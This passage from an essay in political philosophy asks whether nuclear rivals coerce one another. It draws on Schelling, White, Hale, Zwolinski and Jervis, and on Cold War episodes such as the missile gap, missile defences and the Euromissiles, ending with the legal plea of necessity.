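A government can also build weapons to compel a rival. B might announce that it will add fifty missiles every year until A dismantles its new ones. Schelling says that trying to stop something an opponent is already doing has some of the character of compellence, because the opponent has to change course. Anne-Marie Slaughter makes a similar point about the South China Sea in her introduction to the 2020 edition of *Arms and Influence*. She argues that American warships that occasionally sail past China's artificial islands may keep China from firing on them, but could never make it stop building the islands. Trying to compel a rival by outbuilding it would run into the same difficulty without a deadline and a believable promise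 to stop. A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project unless the rival slowed down would also be compellent.

Neither kind of threat fits the complaint that A's minister made to parliament, since A was not obeying B when it built more missiles. A built them out of fear, and Schelling's remarks on assurances help explain why. "One more step and I shoot" gives the listener a choice only if he believes he will be safe if he stops. If he expects to be shot anyway, he has no reason to stop and may have a reason to shoot first. B's second hundred missiles could have this effect on A, because they might be meant for a surprise attack on A's own missiles. The more strongly A believes that B will attack whatever it does, the more reason A has to build. But if B planned to attack regardless, A would have nothing to comply with, so B would not be coercing A, even though A's fear and its need for new weapons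 might then be greatest.

### Why two threats are not like two debts

Suppose A and B do coerce each other, at least into holding back. One might still think that their complaints cancel, like two debts. If each owes the other a million dollars, they can cross out both debts, and each is as well off as if both had paid.

White's (2017) account of what is wrong with threats, in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, makes this comparison doubtful. In his example, Green tells Brown to stay out of Malibu or he will be sorry. Brown stays out, so Green never touches him, and White asks what Brown can complain about. He answers that Green ought not to beat Brown up in any case, but her threat makes Brown responsible for seeing that she doesn't, and Brown should not have to bear that responsibility.

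Suppose Brown sends Green the same threat on the same day. Both stay out of Malibu, and each has to plan around the other's threatened violence. Green's being in the same position does not make Brown's any better. When two people cancel their debts to each other, each gets back what the other owed, but here neither gets anything back. Each can still truthfully say that the other has no right to threaten them. Brown may look foolish complaining about Green while still threatening her, but this shows only that he should also withdraw his own threat.

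White's account also helps explain why B's right to own missiles does not settle the matter. He argues that if it would be wrong to do something to a person, there is a presumption against threatening to do it to influence them. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who does not hand in his reports, but may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if the employee would much rather lose his tyres than his job. *Deterrence and Deontology* assumes that it would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways a country must threaten to use them to maintain deterrence, while acknowledging that some people, including a bishop of London, disagree. If the assumption is correct, there is a presumption against both sides' nuclear threats, apart from any complaint the targeted civilians may have.

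The comparison with Green and Brown is less convincing when each side demands only that the other not attack, because Brown had a right to go to Malibu, whereas A has no right to attack B unprovoked. White discusses a friend who tries to stop a man from cheating on his wife by threatening to cheat on her own husband. He says it matters that she asks only for what the man already owes his wife, and he stresses that his principle states only a presumption. A's complaint is similarly weak when B demands only that A keep the peace, though A may fairly object that B threatens a far larger massacre than keeping the peace requires.

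There may be even less to complain about when each threat is only an answer to the other. Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* describes the typical situation as one in which a potential wrongdoer is about to harm someone unjustly and a defender threatens to retaliate. When A and B threaten each other, each sees itself as the defender and the other as the potential wrongdoer. Both may be mistaken about the other. If neither would ever have attacked, neither is holding back because of the other's threat, and Nozick's sixth condition fails on both sides. They are like two neighbours who each keep a fierce dog in case the other is a burglar, when neither is. The dogs may frighten people and cost a lot to feed, but they have not stopped either neighbour from breaking in. There may therefore have been no coercion on either side, rather than two wrongs that cancel. If a threat does hold a state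 back from aggression, that state has been coerced, but it is badly placed to complain.

This excuse does not cover threats that demand more than peace. If A says "leave the province or we strike" and B replies "leave it yourselves or we strike", the fact that both make the same demand does not make either threat acceptable.

Some of what rivals owe each other can still cancel out, as debts do. If A's threats made B spend ten billion dollars on shelters, and B's threats cost A the same, neither has to compensate the other, although both may still owe an apology and an end to the threats.

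### Zwolinski's objection to Hale

Hale's essay has become popular again on both the left and the right, and Zwolinski thinks its new readers want to use it in two incompatible ways. Some argue that markets are coercive and therefore objectionable. Others use Hale to answer critics of regulation, arguing that markets are coercive too, so coercion is no reason to prefer them to government. Zwolinski replies that if coercion is everywhere, it cannot be a special fault of any one arrangement. A's minister would face the same difficulty if he told parliament that B was coercing the country and then told B's ambassador that A was only doing what every power does.

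Zwolinski tests Hale's argument by applying it to people's bodies. Hale reasons that owners may shut others out of their property, that the state will back them with force, and that this narrows what other people can do. A person's right to decide who may touch her body also narrows what others can do, and the state enforces it too, usually with harsher penalties than for trespass. By Hale's logic, someone who keeps both her kidneys coerces a patient who will die without one of them, and someone who refuses to have sex coerces the person she refuses. Zwolinski thinks these conclusions are unacceptable and show a fault in Hale's concept of coercion.

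Hale's defenders might try to exempt powers that people have by nature. Hale did say that the law neither creates nor destroys workers' power to withhold their labour. Zwolinski answers that Hale calls the use of this power coercion in the same passage. He adds that the law does protect people's bodies, and that anyone who exempts "natural" powers has already judged which refusals are legitimate, a judgment Hale wanted to avoid.

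Zwolinski thinks the underlying problem is Hale's baseline. Hale compares what people can do under one arrangement with what they could do under some other. Every arrangement leaves some people with fewer options than another would, so by this measure none is more coercive than any other, and there is as much coercion in Sweden as in North Korea. Zwolinski calls this "baseline nihilism". The same problem could arise with arsenals. A would have more options if B handed over half its submarines, so on this baseline B coerces A merely by keeping them. B would also coerce A by digging shelters, since they would make A's threats less frightening.

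These are good reasons not to call every gain in a rival's strength coercion. They are much weaker objections to the claim that nuclear rivals coerce each other with threats, because a government that threatens to destroy another country's cities is doing more than refusing to give something up. One can therefore reject Hale's view of the kidney and still hold that mutual deterrence is mutual coercion.

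### Grading the pressure on A and B

Zwolinski wants to keep Hale's idea that we can identify coercion without first deciding who is in the right, and to add a separate judgment of how much each instance matters. He defines coercion as the use of institutionally backed power to restrict what others can do, which includes a zoning law that blocks a road but not a landslide that does the same. In his view, the seriousness of coercion depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain, and how directly one party controls the other. He does not claim that this list is complete.

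The requirement of institutional backing seems hard to apply to A and B, since no authority stands above them. A reader who commented on *Are Markets Coercive?*, Zwolinski's short online summary of the paper, objected that a bandit who says "your money or your life" coerces his victim even if every institution is against him. The objection seems right. But even if coercion does require institutional backing, B's power over A could count as institutional without a world government, because B's missile force belongs to a government with officers and a chain of command.

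The grades vary a good deal with what the rivals are doing. Suppose first that A and B keep all their missiles safely at sea and ask only not to be attacked. Each loses only the option of attacking the other, and Zwolinski treats losing that kind of option as trivial when the law takes it away from would-be assailants. Both also have acceptable alternatives, because neither needs to match every missile the other builds. Neither runs the other's affairs.

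A can no longer stay at a hundred missiles and be safe if both arsenals stand in open fields, neither government will sign a treaty, and whoever strikes first can escape serious retaliation. It may be able to choose between silos and submarines, but it cannot choose to avoid the danger. Zwolinski borrows a similar distinction from Serena Olsaretti, between choosing whether to play a game and choosing moves within it. He applies it to a worker who can choose between employers but cannot choose not to work. His most serious case is a company town with a single employer, where workers must accept dangerous jobs at subsistence wages or go destitute, and the employer can dismiss them at will. A state that could be destroyed without being able to hit back would be in a similar position, because its survival would depend on its rival's decisions.

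In a symmetrical race, B is in exactly the same position. We therefore cannot use the grading to identify which of them is the coercer, but we can use it to show that both are under severe pressure in the open fields and much less at sea. The grading also accommodates the argument from equal power. A rival that can retaliate is harder to control, so equality makes coercion less serious without eliminating it. If B used its missiles to dictate A's foreign policy, the pressure would be more serious again, because A would lose something it was entitled to decide.

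Zwolinski's list leaves out the severity of the threatened harm. He says that a homeowner who forbids strangers to cross her lawn coerces them only trivially. If she laid landmines under the grass, the strangers would lose the same option and still have the pavement, but hardly anyone would call the coercion trivial. Nuclear deterrence likewise takes away an option that nobody should want, by threatening to kill millions of people. Zwolinski could add this factor to his list, and mutual deterrence would then count as serious coercion even in the safest case, with all the missiles at sea.

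Zwolinski expects Hale's followers to answer that the word is only a description, and that the kidney case sounds absurd because readers assume coercion must be bad. He says this answer concedes the argument, since a purely descriptive word cannot support a criticism of anything, but Hale had not meant it to. Zwolinski himself cites Barbara Fried, who wrote a book on Hale and thinks his purpose was probably largely tactical. Opponents of redistribution were defending the existing economy in the name of freedom, and Hale wanted to take that argument away from them. The word could serve a similar purpose in an arms race, where governments tend to call their own weapons defence and their rivals' weapons coercion. Schelling remarks that Americans had come to use "defense" as a euphemism for "military". A government that had to admit its own missiles were coercive too would have to justify them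 by their purpose.

A follower of Hale could also say that Hale had already begun to grade coercion. He wrote that an employer's threat to withhold wages works in proportion to how hard it is to find another job, and that the penalty for not buying something may be light. Zwolinski is right that Hale did not build a moral scale out of these remarks, but Hale did distinguish between how constrained people are and how much they can actually do. He agreed with Carver that traffic police constrain drivers and still let the average person move about more freely. A treaty that held A and B to a hundred missiles each, with inspectors on both sides, would constrain both governments and might leave both with more money and less to fear. Zwolinski would say that the treaty used slight coercion to reduce grave coercion. Hale might have hesitated to say that it reduced coercion, but he would have had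 much the same reasons for supporting it.

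## The view that one side is the coercer, and what the Cold War shows

Anyone who says that neither A nor B coerces the other, or that both do, treats the two rivals alike. Governments seldom see their own arms races that way. Few American officials during the Cold War would have agreed that the United States and the Soviet Union were pressing each other in the same sense, and presumably few Soviet officials would have either. In their view, talk of mutual pressure obscured which side was causing the trouble and which was responding.

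The supposed coercer may be the side that wants gains at the other's expense, the side that moved first, or the side that sets the pace. These may be different countries. A government that wants a neighbour's province may wait for another country to start arming, and a badly frightened government may build faster than anyone.

A rival's aims are most closely tied to coercion. If B wants the border province and built its missiles so that A would not dare refuse, B has made both a demand and a threat. A is still resisting when it arms, but it can fairly say that B left it to choose between arming and giving in, which B cannot say of A.

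### The spiral and deterrence models

Jervis described two explanations for arms races in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, both sides are security seekers, and each would rather that neither side armed than be the only one armed. Each arms because it fears the other, and each takes the other's arms as a sign of hostility. In the deterrence model, one side is an expansionist that would arm even if nobody threatened it, and the other side arms to stop it.

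In the spiral model, B relaxes when A makes a concession and arms further when A threatens it. In the deterrence model, B takes a concession as weakness and asks for more, and only firmness holds it back. Acting on the wrong model can do harm in either case. In his 1978 article, Jervis says that the British were inclined to think Hitler had only limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order, but it helped to destroy Europe. France may have made the opposite mistake in the 1920s, when it kept a large army, moved quickly against German assertiveness, and perhaps made an enemy it could have avoided.

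A government cannot reliably tell from its rival's weapons which model applies, though statesmen often try. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that German forces were already so strong that no combination of powers could attack Germany successfully, and asked what the further weapons were for. His suspicion was right. But a Japanese spokesman had reasoned in much the same way at the London naval conference of 1930, when the United States would allow Japan only 60 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers and Japan wanted 70. The Japanese concluded that the Americans wanted to keep open the possibility of attacking them. Few historians would now say the United States was planning a war of conquest in the Pacific in 1930.

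A concession is also an unreliable test of a rival's motives. If A stops building and B carries on, B may be greedy, but it may also distrust A's announcement, or have signed contracts years earlier that it doesn't want to break. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser separates greed from the wish for security and points out that a state can have both motives. He also notes that a state seeking only security may find expansion useful for protecting itself against a greedy rival. A government that seizes a province might therefore be greedy, afraid of a greedy neighbour, or both.

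### When weapons reveal their owner's aims

Jervis's 1978 article offers a partial way out. The two variables that make the security dilemma milder or more severe also govern how much A can learn from B's buildup, and together they produce four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Frightened states buy what aggressors buy, and may even strike first. Their aims stay hidden. | Frightened states can make do with fewer arms. Very high spending is a clue to aggression, but not proof. |
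| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | Buying offensive arms gives others a warning, but a frightened state may buy them if defence costs too much. | Frightened states have no need of offensive arms, so an aggressor gives itself away early. |

Jervis thinks that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left corner, at least in its leaders' minds, and that most of history belongs in the top right.

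Whether nuclear missiles are good evidence of their owner's motives depends partly on where the owner keeps them. A government can fire a missile from a silo at the other side's cities in revenge, or at the other side's silos in a surprise attack. Both a frightened government and an aggressive one might want many of these missiles, so the number is weak evidence of motive. Submarine missiles were different when Jervis wrote. They were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they could not help find the other side's submarines, which was the hard part of any disarming attack. A government that wanted to threaten its rival's submarines had to buy anti-submarine weapons, and one that wanted to look harmless could decline to buy them. Buying them was still imperfect evidence of motive, because a navy also needs anti-submarine weapons to protect its merchant ships.

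If A and B keep their missiles in silos that a first strike could destroy, A can learn almost nothing about B's aims from B's purchase of a second hundred missiles, though this is when A most needs to know what B intends. If both keep their missiles at sea, A could learn a good deal from what B buys, but it also has less reason to worry.

An expansionist can buy offensive weapons and still claim to be peaceful, because peaceful states sometimes buy them too. Jervis lists several reasons they might. Defence may be too expensive, the state may need to recover territory lost at the start of a war, or it may have promised to help an ally by attacking. Aggressors also buy defences. Churchill reported that in 1936 the German foreign minister expected the countries of Central Europe to begin to feel differently about their foreign policies once Germany's new western forts kept France out. The forts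 would have made it easier for Germany to coerce its eastern neighbours.

### How much a buildup should raise suspicion

Jervis suggested that states which cannot read each other's motives tend to assume the worst. Glaser objects that this is bad reasoning. If a frightened B and a greedy B would build exactly the same missiles, seeing them gives A no reason to change its opinion of B. He then cites Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), which explains how suspicion can grow between states that reason correctly.

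The argument turns on what A thinks B thinks of A. An expansionist B will build in any case, while a B that wants only security will build if it is afraid of A and not otherwise. Let *p* be the chance, in A's opinion, that B is an expansionist, and let *f* be the chance that a peaceful B would be frightened enough to build. Once A sees B building, the chance that B is an expansionist becomes

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

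Suppose, using invented figures, that A initially sees a 20 per cent chance that B is an expansionist. If A is certain that a peaceful B would be afraid, *f* is 1 and the chance stays at 20 per cent, as Glaser says it should. If A thinks a peaceful B might or might not be afraid, and puts *f* at one half, the chance rises to a third. If A is certain that a peaceful B would know it had nothing to fear, *f* is zero and A will conclude that B must be an expansionist. Jervis had concentrated on this last case, in which A does not see how frightening it looks. Kydd's point, as Glaser reports it, is that A will grow more suspicious even if it only thinks it possible that B feels safe. If this added worry leads A to arm, B can make the same calculation about A, and two peaceful states may end up more afraid of each other although neither has made a mistake.

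Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, came close to setting *f* at zero when he defended the North Atlantic Treaty before the Senate in 1949. Senator Tom Connally asked whether any nation not planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Acheson said none did, and added that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. On that assumption, any Soviet reaction to the alliance would have proved Soviet guilt. American officers later became less certain. In a survey Jervis cites, 36 per cent of them thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, they had been divided over whether the Soviet Union wanted the whole world or only part of it.

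A can therefore reasonably fear B even if B has done nothing aggressive. By the same reasoning, restraint is better evidence of B's intentions than a buildup. In this simple model, if B could build arms but does not, it cannot be an expansionist, although a real expansionist might wait a few years until it was ready.

### Who moved first

When aims are hard to read, dates do not settle which side is the coercer, because each side can point to something the other did earlier. An American could say that the nuclear race became serious in the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union began to add intercontinental missiles by the hundred. A Soviet official could reply that the United States had already built many more. The American could say that his country had ordered those missiles because of the alarm that followed Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts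 about Soviet rockets. The Soviet official could then point out that in 1956 the American strategic force already included nearly 1,500 medium bombers, many of which could use bases overseas. The American might answer that the bombers were there to offset the Soviet army in Europe, and the two could trace the dispute all the way back to the Russian Revolution of 1917.

Each side traces the arms race back only to the other's last step. Finding the first move is even harder if states react to what they expect. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, said that even "realistically potential actions" on one side triggered reactions on the other. Such a reaction can come before the action it responds to, or even cause it. If B orders missiles in March because it expects A to order some in June, and A does so on learning of B's order, then B ordered first, but each government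 sincerely believes that it moved second.

One remedy is to begin from a limit that both sides accepted. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths as large as the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Either country could then have identified the first violation without deciding who had been right before 1922. The Soviet Union and the United States had no agreed limit on their long-range missiles until 1972. An agreed limit can also be unfair or accepted under pressure, and the weaker party will then say that starting from it assumes what is in dispute.

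Another way to identify the coercer is to ask who refused a fair offer to stop. This does not require finding the beginning of the race, since the parties can stop at any time. But a government may offer to freeze both arsenals when its own lead is greatest. A state that is behind has to move first to become equal, so neither moving first nor refusing to stop shows that it wants to dominate anyone.

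The appeal to aims has the same problem. According to the reference entry *Arms Race*, scholars who once explained naval races by psychological bias came to explain them by calculation, with a weaker challenger trying to improve its position against a stronger state that defended the status quo. They read even the race between Britain and Germany before 1914 this way. If they are right, the two sides really did differ. But the status quo included a British navy that could threaten German trade, so Britain was exerting pressure even though it wanted no change. Calling the challenger the coercer means treating the existing distribution of power as the proper baseline.

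Historians can avoid some of these disputes by asking only whether each buildup would have happened without the other side's weapons. The answer differs from one part of the Cold War to another.

### The missile gap

After Sputnik, many Americans expected the Soviet Union to deploy intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States could. According to a national intelligence estimate of August 1958, the Soviet Union could have 100 ready in 1960 and 500 by 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, with Kennedy in office, another estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.

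American programmes still went ahead. McNamara said in *Mutual Deterrence* (1967) that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 656 missile launchers on 41 Polaris submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers. The alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he calculated that 400 of them would destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

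The Soviet Union helped cause this buildup, even though the missiles that frightened the Americans did not exist. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, notes that Khrushchev did what he could to make the world believe he had a larger force than he did, and that he succeeded. A robber with a toy pistol can coerce somebody who thinks it is real. Khrushchev seems to have hoped to frighten the West into treating him with more respect, but the fear he created helped lead the United States to build a great many missiles.

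Wohlstetter, a strategist who thought that American talk of an arms race was mostly wrong, also objects to the phrase "missile gap". The Americans overestimated only the Soviet Union's intercontinental missiles. Over the same period they underestimated its medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Europe, and by 1963 the two errors roughly offset each other. The Soviet Union had been arming quite energetically, but mostly against America's allies.

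Fear of the gap still cannot explain everything the United States went on to build. On 5 December 1962, more than a year after the lower estimate, McNamara advised Kennedy to buy twice the strategic forces that any reasonable person would say the country needed. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, prints the conversation in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). Kennedy asked whether the extra weapons would deter, and McNamara said that they would, and that they would also give Americans confidence in their power to deter. McNamara was reacting more to uncertainty about the Soviet Union than to anything it had deployed. The record up to 1962 supports the claim that the United States was frightened, but gives much less support to the claim that it had no choice about the size of its force.

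### Missile defences and multiple warheads

By 1967 McNamara had changed his mind about the effects of such purchases. In a speech to editors and publishers in San Francisco on 18 September, he said that a nuclear buildup by one side necessarily triggered a reaction by the other, whatever the two sides intended. He said this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuelled the arms race.

His main example was missile defence. The Soviet Union was deploying an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted one too. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara argued that if the United States built a heavy system to protect the whole country, the Soviet Union would have a strong motive to add enough missiles to cancel it out. Time's *Kissinger*, written while Americans were arguing about the system, explains that scientists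 expected the attacker to win such a contest because adding decoys and multiple warheads to a missile was easier and cheaper than building defences that could stop them.

The United States was already reacting to the Soviet system in this way. In its budget for 1967 the Johnson administration sped up work on the Poseidon submarine missile, partly in case the Soviet defences turned out larger than expected. Poseidon could carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and so could the Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit missile defences severely. The agreement ruled out the large-scale defences that had justified the new warheads, but the United States kept the warheads, and the Soviet Union later put multiple warheads on its own missiles.

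This is probably the best example of action and reaction in the Cold War, and it is hard to find a coercer in it. A country that shoots down incoming missiles is defending its people. But as Jervis explains, where each side relies on being able to retaliate, a government that could protect its cities would be free to threaten others, so defences look offensive to the other side. The warheads meant to restore the balance were also threatening, since one missile carrying several accurate warheads could destroy several missiles in their silos. Each government had a defensible reason for its own step, but that step gave its rival good reason to respond.

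Domestic politics also played a part. In the same speech, McNamara argued at length against missile defences and then announced that the United States would deploy a limited system directed at China. Until that year he had resisted the Joint Chiefs. Krepon calls the speech "deeply conflicted" and recommends an essay by Morton Halperin on the bureaucratic and domestic politics behind the decision. McNamara also complained in the speech of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, by which he meant that once a weapon works, people in many quarters press the government to buy far more of it than prudence requires.

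Such pressure weakens the claim that the rival left no alternative, though the rival may also be a cause. An older essay reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) gives several plausible principles of arms competition, including that larger and more active defence programmes on both sides give hard-line officials more influence over policy. If so, A's missiles strengthen the people in B who want missiles, and B's missiles then strengthen their counterparts in A. The essay warns that such general principles can easily mislead, but this one would explain how a service chief's ambition and a rival's buildup could both cause the same purchase.

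### Wohlstetter's evidence against a race

Wohlstetter thought the evidence contradicted the theory of action and reaction. He took its central claim to be that American planners always overestimated future Soviet forces, built to meet the exaggerated threat, and so forced the Soviet Union to build more. To test this, he compared the predictions of Soviet missiles and bombers in the defence secretary's annual statements to Congress, from 1962 onwards, with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the dates the predictions covered.

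Of the 51 predictions, most of which gave a low and a high figure, only two had a midpoint that was too high. In 42 cases the Soviet force turned out larger than even the high figure. Wohlstetter also counted only the missiles that the Soviet Union had yet to start building when each prediction was made. On that count, the real increase in intercontinental missiles averaged three times the middle of the predicted range, and the increase in submarine missiles was about double it. The Americans did not seem to learn from these errors. In 1965 McNamara saw no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a force as large as the American one. Between October 1966 and October 1967 the number of Soviet intercontinental launchers rose from 340 to 720, and the Pentagon predicted that the buildup would slow down.

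*Rivals, but No "Race"* (Wohlstetter, 1974), the second part of the article, found that American forces were shrinking by most measures. In 1974 dollars, the strategic budget fell from more than 19 billion in the peak years between 1956 and 1961 to 6.77 billion by 1974. The total explosive power of the arsenal had once been two and a half times its 1972 level. The number of offensive warheads had grown by about half since the end of the 1950s, but the average warhead was less than a quarter as powerful. Wohlstetter thought critics had missed the decline because they noticed each new missile when Congress argued about it but paid no attention when the air force retired its old bombers.

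Wohlstetter also attacked the reasoning. A 1958 study had described a scenario in which the Soviet Union would need more than 50,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, which might drive the West to build half a million in reply. Half a million missiles would have cost more than the American national product, and Wohlstetter thought it obvious that any government would give up long before then. A large threat can discourage a reply, and McNamara had cited the size and likely growth of Soviet forces as a reason not to build a heavy missile defence. When the threat is small, a rival may be encouraged to build up because the advantage seems inexpensive to gain. Wohlstetter tentatively suggested that the Soviet Union might have passed the American total partly because it expected the Americans not to respond.

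These are serious objections to the idea of a spiral that no one can stop, and they count against Soviet claims that American growth was driving the arms race around 1970. They are much weaker evidence that neither side had caused the other's buildup. The predictions begin in February 1962, after the worst overestimate of the period and after Kennedy had inherited or ordered much of the new missile force. The budget figures begin near a peak, when the United States was paying for bombers, air defences and the first missiles at once, and missiles were cheaper to maintain. By 1972 the country was also replacing single warheads with multiple ones. This lowered the force's total explosive power but let it hit more targets, and a Soviet planner worried about his silos would have counted warheads rather than explosive power.

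An American underestimate also doesn't explain why the Soviet Union was building. With a couple of hundred intercontinental missiles in 1964 or 1965, against an opponent with several times as many, it would have had a strong reason to catch up even if it wanted only security. Wohlstetter quotes students of the subject who describe the interactions between the two arsenals as "muffled, lagged and very complex". We would expect a lag of several years if Soviet leaders ordered missiles in response to the American lead of the early 1960s and received them after the American force had stopped growing.

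### Soviet building when the United States slowed

In 1979 Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that Soviet spending had shown no response to American restraint, since the Soviets built whether the Americans built or cut. If Brown was right, the Soviet buildup fails the test of causation, because it would have happened anyway. His remark became the best-known short statement of the view that only one side was setting the pace of the arms race.

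Kyle Balzer of the American Enterprise Institute defends this view in an essay in *Relearning Escalation Dynamics to Win the New Cold War*, by Heinrichs, Tully and colleagues. He calls the action-reaction theory a myth. He argues that McNamara held back a heavier and more accurate missile and a new supersonic bomber in the hope that the Soviet Union would slow down. American forces levelled off in the mid-1960s, but Soviet nuclear forces grew nearly sixfold between 1965 and 1980. By the mid-1970s, Soviet missiles could carry about twice the payload of American ones.

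Balzer offers two explanations for this, with different implications for who coerced whom. One is that Soviet planners rejected the idea of a stalemate. He quotes an officer of the Soviet general staff who said that even a temporary technological lead allowed a country to apply political pressure in peacetime. This is an expansionist motive for coercion, and if it guided Soviet policy, the case against the Soviet Union is strong. It is less clear that it did, or that American planners thought differently, since Balzer himself praises the United States for seeking a technological lead and using it.

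His other explanation is that the Soviet defence industry built what it wanted. Another staff officer recalled that the factories ignored what the military wanted, and a missile designer described an arms race inside the industry. Balzer concludes that the threefold increase in Soviet weapons during the 1970s would have happened whatever the United States had done. Officers who blame the factories may be protecting their own reputations. If their account is accurate, American actions do not excuse the Soviet buildup, but the account does not show that the buildup had an aggressive purpose either. A government that builds missiles to keep its factories busy endangers its neighbours, who may have to arm against it, but it is not using the missiles to coerce them.

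The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), like Balzer, favours a stronger American arsenal. It goes further in denying that the action-reaction account has ever had any scholarly or empirical basis. The missile gap and the multiple warheads make that hard to believe. Some years earlier, Krepon had defended a looser version of the theory. He wrote that Washington and Moscow were not always in lockstep but always competed, and that each kept finding something to compensate for because their forces differed and their weapons took different lengths of time to arrive. He quotes Brown's remark with approval, as a sadder and wiser view than either extreme.

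Krepon's version is easier to defend but harder to test. If a reaction can differ in kind from the action and come ten years later, almost any weapons purchase will count as one. Wohlstetter had complained that a theory which counted every response, including doing nothing, was a "portentous tautology". Anyone who claims that an American programme caused a Soviet one has to say which Soviet weapon would otherwise not have existed.

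By that standard, the Soviet plea looks reasonable for the 1960s and weaker for the 1970s. At the start of the 1960s, the Soviet Union was far behind and had good reason to want a force that could survive an attack. By the early 1970s, it had more missiles than the United States and was still building. It could still point to the new American warheads, so "restraint" overstates how much the United States held back in those years. But an American official who said in 1979 that his country was responding to Soviet growth had better evidence than McNamara had in 1962.

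### The missiles in Europe

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile that could reach all of Western Europe. West European governments doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Hamburg, and several wanted American missiles on their soil. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles, and offered in the meantime to negotiate limits on both sides' weapons. The first American missiles arrived in late 1983. On 8 December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate both countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles.

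Balzer thinks this episode refutes the spiral model, because the Americans deployed missiles and the Soviet Union gave way. He cites a Soviet planner who said his side was already compromising when the United States had deployed barely a third of the missiles, and Soviet officials who compared the Pershing II to a gun pointed at their heads. The deterrence model fits these facts well, but it fits the start of the episode less well, because the Soviet delegation walked out of the negotiations when the missiles arrived, and the agreement came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. Perhaps the missiles persuaded him, or perhaps he was more willing than his predecessors to believe that the West would not attack. He told the Politburo in 1986 that if they refused to move from their old positions they would lose in the end, which is consistent with either explanation.

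If Balzer is right about the cause, his account counts against the claim that the Soviet Union was the only coercer. NATO wanted the SS-20s gone and said it would deploy American missiles if they stayed. It did so, and the Soviet Union removed the SS-20s partly to be rid of the American missiles. This meets Nozick's conditions better than almost any other episode in the arms race, and the successful coercer was the United States. Balzer could reply that the SS-20s had held Western Europe hostage, so NATO was answering a threat and was entitled to do so. On a moralized account, that might mean it was not coercion at all. On Anderson's or Hale's account, it would be justified coercion, and the Soviet officials who spoke of a gun at their heads would have described it correctly.

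## The view that both rivals lose the excuse and answer to outsiders

The missiles that NATO and the Soviet Union deployed in Europe also endangered Austria and Sweden, neutral countries that could have expected fallout from a war. Austrians and Swedes had little reason to care which side had forced the other to build. Each side could truthfully have said that it feared the other, but the Austrians and Swedes could have answered that each had also done much to frighten the other.

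On the view that both rivals lose the excuse, neither can justify harm to an outsider by citing pressure that it helped to create. Suppose fallout from A's and B's warhead tests drifts over the neutral country C. If A says that B left it no choice, C can reply that A helped to put B in the same position. A and B may still argue about what they owe each other, but nobody has to decide whether the pressure amounted to coercion or who began it. That is an advantage when each side can always point to an earlier move by the other.

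People who help cause a predicament should arguably still be able to use it as an excuse. Most people would let a careless hiker lost in a blizzard break into an empty hut. Lawyers have worked on this question in the law of state responsibility and the criminal law of self-defence. Nobody wrote either with arms races in mind, so applying them to A and B is an inference.

### Necessity and the contribution rule

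A state sometimes admits that it broke an obligation but says that it had to. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (2001), a set of articles and commentary by a United Nations body of legal experts, sets out the conditions for this plea of "necessity". The act must be the state's only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is due, or of the international community as a whole. Under paragraph 2(b), a state cannot plead necessity if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

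The plea of necessity is a good model for what rivals might say to outsiders because, unlike self-defence, it does not depend on anything the injured state has done. The Commission's example of its abuse comes from August 1914, when Germany occupied neutral Luxembourg and Belgium. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the Reichstag that necessity knows no law. He justified the invasions by pointing to a rival, saying that France stood ready to invade and could wait, while Germany could not.

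Under the commentary to paragraph 2(b), a contribution bars the plea only if it is "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". A two-sided race easily meets this threshold, because A's hundred new missiles are nearly all that B says it fears, and vice versa.

The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of the rule in 1997, in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, pleading a "state of ecological necessity" because it feared for its wildlife and for Budapest's drinking water. The Court accepted that these were essential interests but found that the danger was uncertain and not imminent, and that Hungary had other remedies, such as purifying the river water, even if they cost more.

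The Court added that even if a state of necessity had existed, Hungary could not have relied on it, because Hungary had helped to bring it about. Hungary presumably knew what the existing studies said when it signed the treaty. It asked to slow the work down in 1983 and to speed it up in 1989, then stopped work three months later. The Court did not say that any of these decisions was dishonest or foolish. This part of the judgment is weaker authority than it looks, because the plea had already failed on other grounds.

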